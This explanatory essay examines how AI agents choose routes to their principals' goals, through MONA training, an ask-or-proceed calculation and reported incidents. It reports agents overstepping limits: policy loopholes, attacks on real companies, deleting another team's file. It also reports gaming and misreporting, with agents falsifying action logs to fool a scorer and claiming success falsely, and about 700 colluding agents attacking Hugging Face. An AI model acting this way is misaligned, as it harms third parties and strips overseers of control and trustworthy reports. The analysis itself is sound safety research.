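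Researchers at Google DeepMind later built a similar idea into a training method. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, start from reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns by trial and error to earn rewards. Ordinarily it learns a policy $\pi$, a rule for choosing an action in each situation $s_i$, that satisfies

$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_{\pi}\Big( r(s_i,\pi(s_i)) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j,\pi(s_j))\Big]\Big)$$

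The first term is the immediate reward for an action. The second is the sum of the rewards the system can expect later, where $\gamma$ determines how much less a distant reward counts. Because of the second term, the system can learn to take an odd-looking step now for a reward several steps away. It learns clever plans this way, but also multi-step reward hacking, in which several steps together earn a high reward in a way the designers did not want.

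MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval," replaces the rule with

$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_{\pi}\big( r^{I}(s_i,\pi(s_i)) + r^{A}(s_i,\pi(s_i))\big)$$

Here $r^{I}$ is the immediate reward and $r^{A}$ is approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. The system can still learn to take steps whose benefits come later, but only if the overseer can see in advance why they are worth taking.

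In one experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash summarised simulated loan applications, leaving out each applicant's nationality. It then accepted or rejected each application after reading only its own summary. The researchers rigged the data so that the correct decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones. Whether an applicant's income exceeded their expenses predicted the correct decision in only 70 percent of cases. A second model read the summaries and penalised any reference to nationality.

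With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model soon scored higher than it could have without using nationality, though its summaries were almost never penalised. It had learned to convey nationality through tone. It wrote favourably of the debt-to-income ratio of a Welsh teacher who earned 61,468 dollars and spent 61,113, but for an English teacher with identical figures, it stressed how little money she had left. When the researchers swapped only the nationalities, this model's score fell sharply. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as possible without knowing nationality, and the swap did not change its score. Both models received the same rewards, but MONA prevented the reward for the final decision from influencing how the model learned to write the summary.

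The researchers then passed each summary to a fixed copy of the decision-maker and based approval instead on how well the copy's decision turned out. The model went back to hiding nationality in the tone of its summaries. This experiment illustrates the worry about ratification, because approval that depends on results rewards whatever produced them, including a route that the overseer has not noticed and would reject.

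MONA has two limits that matter for delegation. It removes the incentive for schemes that need several steps, but an agent can send a forged certificate in a single email, and MONA won't discourage this if the overseer can't detect the forgery. Farquhar and colleagues also acknowledge that the system still has an incentive to make the overseer think well of its next action.

The method also reduces performance. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that expert observers thought was a blunder but later recognised as brilliant. A system trained with MONA would struggle to learn such a move, since no overseer would have approved it in advance. In Go this limitation would bring no benefit, because the rules define winning exactly. With a refund it might be worth accepting, since the principal may be unable to tell whether a baffling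 route is brilliant or fraudulent. Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and recommended it for more capable ones whose plans people can't evaluate.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examined what happens when approval is imperfect. In this small simulated world, the agent is supposed to push one box into a hole, where a camera detects it and ends the task. The agent can cheat by blocking the camera and pushing in a second box. In the original researchers' data, an agent trained in the ordinary way cheated in 91.5 percent of runs. An agent trained with MONA and flawless approval never cheated and did what the researchers intended in 99.9 percent of runs.

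Heath replaced the flawless approval with predictions from simple models, trained on examples to estimate how likely an action was to belong to intended behaviour or to cheating. The best agent trained this way never cheated either, but it did the intended task in only 11.9 percent of runs. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, against roughly a million in the original work, and mostly ran each version once. The result may therefore reflect too little training, and an agent that fails this often has little opportunity to cheat. An agent that doesn't ask its principal has only predicted approval to rely on, and this result does not yet show that predicted approval can be both safe and useful.

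### Proceeding, asking or dropping the route

A high chance of approval does not always justify going ahead. In an example from Arbital, Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge that has a 1 percent chance of collapsing, and he thinks Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, Arthur will drive across, because crossing has a 99 percent chance of being the best action. Christiano proposes that Hugh instead rate actions by the risk Arthur knowingly takes, and rate a collapse far lower than an unnecessary detour.

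A small calculation shows how this affects the decision to ask. Let $p$ be the chance that the principal would endorse a route. Suppose that an endorsed route is worth 10 to the principal, an unwelcome one costs them 100, and asking costs 2 in time and attention. If the agent drops the route, nothing changes. The expected values are

$$\text{proceed: } 10p - 100(1-p) \qquad \text{ask: } 10p - 2 \qquad \text{drop: } 0$$

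An agent that asks gains 10 if the principal agrees and nothing if they refuse, and loses 2 either way. Proceeding beats asking only if $100(1-p)$ is less than 2, so $p$ must exceed 0.98. Asking beats dropping the route only if $10p$ is more than 2, so $p$ must exceed 0.2. The agent should therefore ask when $p$ is between 0.2 and 0.98.

More generally, if $G$ is the gain, $L$ the loss and $c$ the cost of asking, the upper threshold is $1 - c/L$ and the lower one is $c/G$. The gain does not affect the upper threshold because a principal who approves of the route receives the gain whether or not the agent asks. An agent therefore can't justify not asking by pointing to how much the route would achieve.

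If an unwelcome route would mean a loss of only 5, the upper threshold falls to 0.6. A phone call the principal would rather have avoided might be a loss of about this size, while a bank dispute that ends their chances of a spring booking is closer to the loss of 100. The table gives the expected values for several levels of confidence.

| Chance of endorsement | Ask | Proceed, if an unwelcome route costs 100 | Proceed, if it costs 5 |
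|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −1.0 | −89.0 | −3.5 |
| 0.50 | 3.0 | −45.0 | 2.5 |
| 0.70 | 5.0 | −23.0 | 5.5 |
| 0.95 | 7.5 | 4.5 | 9.25 |
| 0.99 | 7.9 | 8.9 | 9.85 |

If an agent is 95 percent sure that its principal would approve of the riskier route, taking that route would do more good than harm on average, but asking first would be better still.

This calculation assumes that the losses fall on the principal, so it doesn't apply to the forged certificate, which the agent should rule out before estimating whether anyone would approve. It also assumes that the agent has nothing else to try if it drops the route. If a second email would be worth 4, asking about the dispute is worthwhile only when $p$ exceeds a third.

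Another assumption is that the principal answers in time. If the venue's deadline is this evening and the principal is on a long flight, waiting for an answer could cost almost the whole refund. If the possible loss is 100, asking is never the best choice once it costs more than about 9.1. The agent should then proceed if $p$ is above 0.91 and otherwise drop the route.

The most doubtful assumption is that the principal considers the question properly. Suppose a principal catches only 13.6 percent of the routes they would not want, the testers' refusal rate in Anthropic's experiment, and approves all the others. With a loss of 100, asking is then not the best choice at any value of $p$. An agent that asks about everything may cause this inattention through approval fatigue.

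Questions about a whole plan seem more useful. Users of Claude Code reject 39 percent of the plans it shows them. An agent that knew only that figure would set $p$ at 0.61. If asking does 2 units of harm, the agent should show the plan whenever carrying out an unwelcome one would do more than about 5 units.

The agent's estimate of $p$ may be wrong too. An agent that puts it at 0.99 when the true figure is 0.8 will go ahead when it should ask, and it cannot detect the mistake from its own calculation. For high-stakes decisions, Christiano suggests that Hugh should sometimes make Arthur consult him even when Arthur knows the answer, so that Arthur will also ask when he only thinks he knows.

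In one recent case, AI agents seem to have correctly predicted disapproval and carried on anyway. Großmann cites an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, into a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some of the agents recognised that the attack was outside what anyone had intended. One gave its reasons for continuing: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." For those agents $p$ was close to zero, so they should have dropped the route on any of the figures above. A better estimate of what people would endorse would not have helped, because they did not act on the estimate they had.

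A developer can have a separate system decide whether a command should run, as Anthropic did with its automatic check for Claude Code, so that the decision doesn't rely on the agent's willingness to ask. The system's value depends on how rarely it interrupts harmless work as well as how many dangerous commands it catches, since a check that blocked everything would catch them all.

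## Judging the routes AI agents have taken

Anyone deciding whether to block an agent's command, or to complain about it afterwards, needs a standard for judging routes, and the three candidates often give different results. The table applies them to the five ways of recovering the deposit. It assumes that the principal pictured an email to the venue but wrote only "Please get the venue deposit refunded."

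| Route | Plan standard | Reasonable-route standard | Endorsement standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| Phone call | Forbids | Allows | Allows, for nearly every principal |
| Bank dispute | Forbids | Allows once the venue has ignored requests, unless the agent has notice of the spring plan | Depends on whether the principal wants to deal with the venue again |
| Forged certificate | Unclear | Forbids | Forbids for most principals |
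| Misaddressed email | Allows | Allows | Allows |

Only the plan standard forbids the phone call, because the principal had pictured an email. If the principal had written "Don't phone," all three standards would forbid it.

The bank dispute can meet either of the other two standards without meeting both. It may be reasonable but unwelcome, as it is to the principal who hopes for a spring booking but hasn't said so. Conversely, a principal who is already furious with the venue might endorse a dispute on the first day, when a reasonable reader of the request would still start by asking for the money.

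Only the reasonable-route standard forbids the forged certificate outright, since the plan doesn't mention attachments and some principals would endorse the fraud.

All three standards allow the misaddressed email, because they judge the agent's choice of route and not how carefully the agent carried it out.

### A ticket that customers could not change

In November 2025, Anthropic published the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a report on its tests of the model. In one test, the model played a customer service agent for an airline whose policy prohibited customers from changing flights on a basic economy ticket. The test's designers expected the model to refuse when a customer asked for a change.

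The model found two ways around the rule. The system card, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.5*, calls them loopholes. In the first, the model treated cancelling a ticket and booking another as different from changing it. The second used the upgrade policy, which let customers with basic economy tickets move to a higher cabin class, where tickets allowed flight changes. The model could upgrade the customer, change the flights and, if the customer wished, move them back down afterwards. In one run, it reasoned that this "would be within policy!"

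The model lost marks for this because the scoring rules required an outright refusal. Yet when Anthropic announced the model, it called the upgrade an "insightful (and legitimate)" solution and presented it as evidence that Claude had become too capable for the test.

The agent was working for the airline, whose plan was to refuse such requests, so both loopholes were wrong under the plan standard. If the customer were the principal, there would be little to object to, since they wanted a different flight and got one.

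A reasonable reading of this rule depends on why an airline would have it. The most likely reason is to make people who want flexibility pay for it, and a customer who upgrades and pays the difference has done so. An employee who suggested this would be selling one of the airline's own products. But if the airline then moved the customer back down and returned the difference in price, the customer would have a flexible ticket at the basic fare, and no reasonable employee would think the airline wanted to offer that. Cancelling and rebooking raises the same issue, because it defeats the rule only if the customer gets most of their money back.

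The airline is imaginary, so nobody can ask it what it would have endorsed. The scoring rules are the closest substitute, but the designers had not foreseen the upgrade, so the rules show what they planned, not what they would have thought of the model's idea. Other AI models disagreed about the case. Grok 4.1, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 sided with the airline, while Claude Opus called it a tough decision and leaned towards helping the customer.

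The standards therefore disagree, at least about the paid upgrade. However, the model stopped using the loopholes when Anthropic reworded the policy to say that the intent was to prevent any path to a modification. The model had apparently misjudged how far the rule extended.

### Exercises that reached real companies

Anthropic also tests its models' hacking ability with capture-the-flag challenges. The model receives a fictional scenario and has to break into a target machine to retrieve hidden data, called the flag. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that models had broken into three real organisations' systems during such tests. It described the challenge as open-ended, with no method prescribed. In September, Anthropic's fuller report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, added a fourth incident.

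In all four incidents, the prompt told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected to the real internet. None of the prompts specified which systems were part of the exercise or limited where the model could look for the flag.

| Model | What it did | What it took to be real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Said repeatedly that its surroundings were simulated |
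| Internal research model | Broke into unrelated third-party accounts, then stopped | Concluded that it was in a replica of the entire internet, and later realised that it was not |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company whose name resembled the fictional target's, and deleted some of its records | Recognised that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic had not yet studied this incident in depth |

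Anthropic planned for each model to attack a fictional target on an isolated network. Anthropic relied on the network being isolated, much as the gunman relied on his bullet going where he aimed. Attacks on outside companies depart from that plan, even though no instruction mentioned those companies.

At first, an agent told that nothing real was within reach could reasonably infer that whatever it reached was part of the exercise. This was roughly Anthropic's view in July, when it said that the incidents were closer to operational failures. But under section 2.02 of the Restatement, a reasonable reader also considers the circumstances of which they have notice. These runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, and signs that the internet was real accumulated. An agent that saw those signs should have stopped doing things that were acceptable only in an exercise.

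Claude Opus 4.7 had even less excuse, since it knew that the company was real. It inferred permission from the company's name and from its own ability to reach the company's systems from the exercise network. An agent that saw the deposit request and opened a bank dispute against another business with a similar name would make the same sort of mistake, with less serious consequences.

Anthropic would not have endorsed any of these attacks, and even if it had, it lacked the authority to consent for the companies. The attacks were wrong by all of the standards, though there is some doubt about the internal research model's early conduct, when it was still trying to work out where it was.

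By September, Anthropic had changed its mind and judged the conduct misaligned. It found "biased reasoning," in which the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing the task even when this could do harm.

Much of the evidence about Mythos 5 comes from resampling experiments, in which researchers restart a model from a point in the record, change the evidence it sees and observe what it does. When they made it clearer that the surroundings were real, Mythos 5 became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions changed little, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed individual pieces of the evidence to separate copies of Mythos 5, without the preceding events. These copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real.

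The internal research model did stop as soon as it realised its mistake. But when Anthropic reran it from points in the same record, it usually continued the attack, so its good behaviour may have been luck.

Anthropic was assessing its own products, and it has signed an agreement for METR to investigate independently. It stresses that the models never tried to conceal what they had done and never pursued anything except the exercise. That makes the incidents more relevant here, because the models were pursuing the goal Anthropic had given them and went wrong in what they did to achieve it.

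### Agents that expected a check on their route

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which each agent had to capture a flag by exploiting a specified software weakness. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident mainly to a research prototype that the company had never intended to release.

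Many of these agents had impossible tasks because the specified weakness could not be exploited. Within hours, they had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task without breaking into anything. They could have submitted these flags and passed, but they believed that the automated scorer would read the record of each agent's actions and reject a flag obtained in an unintended way.

The agents called such a scorer "causal." They had in effect assumed that OpenAI applied a non-deviance condition, under which the right outcome counts only if it comes about by the right route. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not implemented any such check.

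The agents responded by trying to make the wrong route look like the right one. They tried to replace the target software with an easier version, interfere with the scoring and falsify the records of their own actions. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. They did not find a general way to deceive the scorer during the period METR studied.

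OpenAI planned for each agent to work alone on its own target. It also had an unusually strong reason to care about the route. A refund is worth 2,000 dollars however it arrives, but a flag is useful only as evidence that the agent can exploit the weakness. An agent that gets the flag some other way hasn't provided the information the test was designed to produce. The means was therefore part of what OpenAI wanted, just as denying the killings was part of what McCoy wanted.

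A reasonable reading allowed an agent to try hard, conclude that the task was impossible and report this, but not to attack another company. OpenAI would not have endorsed such an attack, which fails all three standards.

METR found that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside the scope of their tasks. They joined because they thought the research into cheating would be widely useful, and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers." Of the 533 agents active on the message board when the attack began, more than 90 percent soon took part, though some perhaps only briefly.

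The agents' attempts at concealment are further evidence that they knew they had left the intended route. At least a fifth of the agents in METR's sample expressed a clear interest in tampering with their own records, and about 7 percent of the records contained falsified actions, all of them small tests. The agents that gave a reason for tampering said they wanted to deceive the scorer, not people, but an agent that wants to disguise its route from either expects someone to reject it.

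The investigators had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 very long records, so they relied heavily on AI agents to read them. OpenAI could also remove confidential details from their report. METR says the report leaves out nothing important to its conclusions, except where it notes an omission.

### Misreading a limit and ignoring one

An agent may take a forbidden route because it has misunderstood the limits, or because it understands them and takes it anyway. One way to tell which is to make the limit clearer and see whether the agent behaves differently. Claude Opus 4.5 stopped using loopholes when the airline's policy stated its purpose. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company much less often after researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Clearer evidence had little effect on Mythos 5 until the evidence was overwhelming, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face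 had already recognised the limit without help.

Asking the agent is less reliable. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), defines cheating as taking an out-of-scope or explicitly disallowed action to reach a goal by a shortcut or unintended solution. Every model AISI tested for this on hacking tasks tried to cheat at least some of the time. When AISI asked about this afterwards, the models did not consistently admit it, and they described their actions as wrong less than half the time. Some admitted the action but said the rules permitted it, which AISI thinks may reflect a real misunderstanding.

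A model's written reasoning is more informative when it addresses the action, but often it doesn't. AISI found cases in which a model explicitly considered whether something would be cheating and then did it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's review, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), quotes a finding that 72 percent of such episodes include a stated rationale, often one that treats the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. Such a rationale might be an honest mistake or an excuse, and the words alone may not show which.

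Mythos 5 is hard to classify for this reason. It repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, which would make the attack a mistake, but it also wrote several times that its next step would work either way. When Anthropic questioned it afterwards, it admitted possible harm more readily if told that no outsider would see its answers. Anthropic concedes that in July it put too much weight on its models' stated beliefs. AISI has been more cautious about an incident in its own testing. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI had not told the models to avoid the internet, and was not yet sure when the agent understood that its actions were real.

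This uncertainty matters less under the reasonable-route standard, which depends on what the agent had notice of as well as what it believed. An agent that explains away every sign that it is harming real people still had notice of those signs. The plan standard doesn't depend on the agent's beliefs.

The difference matters more when the principal decides what to do next. A better instruction can correct a misreading, though even a good one can't list every unwanted route. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants detectable shortcuts in ordinary computing tasks and varies how much the prompt tells the agent about them, to test whether a warning also prevents exploits it doesn't cover.

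An agent that knowingly crosses a limit needs a remedy such as different training or a system that blocks its actions, not a clearer instruction. Anthropic's tests suggest that such a system should not rely too much on the agent's own account. One Anthropic monitor that read the models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it relied on the model's reasoning that nothing was real. Claude Code's automatic check would have blocked two of the three incidents that Anthropic studied closely.

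### How often agents take forbidden routes

These incidents came to light because they were serious, so they can't show how common such conduct is. The security company Gray Swan measures this directly. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which it launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan has tested 20 models. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives the full range, from which these results come:

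| Model | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Gray Swan counts three kinds of conduct as cheating: tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should not cross. An agent that tampers with the scorer only appears to have succeeded, so its principal has no more reason to be satisfied than one whose agent reports a refund that never arrived.

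An agent that crosses a boundary can still produce the real result. In one scenario, an agent has to free up space in a build cache, a store of files that several software teams share. It freed the space by deleting a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. A reasonable reader of the request would have looked for files that nobody needed, and a principal who has to share the cache with that team would hardly have endorsed the deletion. As with the forged certificate, the principal gets the result in a way that harms someone else.

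Because the overall score combines all three kinds, it doesn't show how often agents reach a real result by a forbidden route. It also doesn't show whether an agent's lapses are spread evenly across scenarios. An average of 0.8 percent could come from an agent that cheats in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the other 24, which would matter to a principal whose task resembled that one. The estimates are also imprecise, and the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. But that imprecision can't explain a gap as wide as the one between GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

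TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw* describes a smaller experiment that more closely resembles the refund case. The security company Aikido found that an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 exploited a flaw in a gym's booking system in nine of ten attempts. Someone who asks for a place in a class probably expects the agent to use the booking page as other customers do. Aikido tested one version of the agent on one artificial application, with the model's extended reasoning switched off, and its researchers thought more reasoning would probably have led to more refusals.

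Severe cases seem to be rarer in everyday use. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. Around 2 percent included severe cases of evading monitoring, and a similar share included severe cases of misrepresenting success. Some agents merged code into a project's main version without authorisation. Another removed a test it had failed to convert, then reported that it had converted the tests. These percentages are not comparable with Gray Swan's, since real users seldom set tasks designed to tempt an agent.

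Users' complaints suggest that cheating is only a small part of what bothers them. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents, which an AI classifier sorted into overlapping categories. It labelled 43 percent as overeagerness and only 6 percent as reward hacking. About four-fifths of the reports involved minor harm or none. Nobody has verified the reports, and people are more likely to post about an agent that annoyed them than about one that did what they wanted, so the collection can't show how often agents misbehave.

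Evidence from late November 2026 suggests that an agent is also more likely to cheat after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) reports 17 experiments on six leading models, with 20,111 agents in all. When agents learned that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33 percent cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Among those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated.

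Some of these agents have a partial defence. An instruction that passing work will be accepted could suggest that the principal doesn't care how the work passes, and seeing a cheat accepted seems to confirm this. Agency law also lets an agent presume that its principal wants it to proceed in the usual way, and a new member of a team learns what is usual by watching the others. An agent that copies an accepted cheat may therefore have misunderstood its principal despite having fairly good evidence for its interpretation.

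Agents that saw the principal's side reject the cheat cannot use that defence. Vaid changed only the label on the cheat, and most agents copied the cheat even when it was labelled "rejected." When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 percent of agents still cheated.
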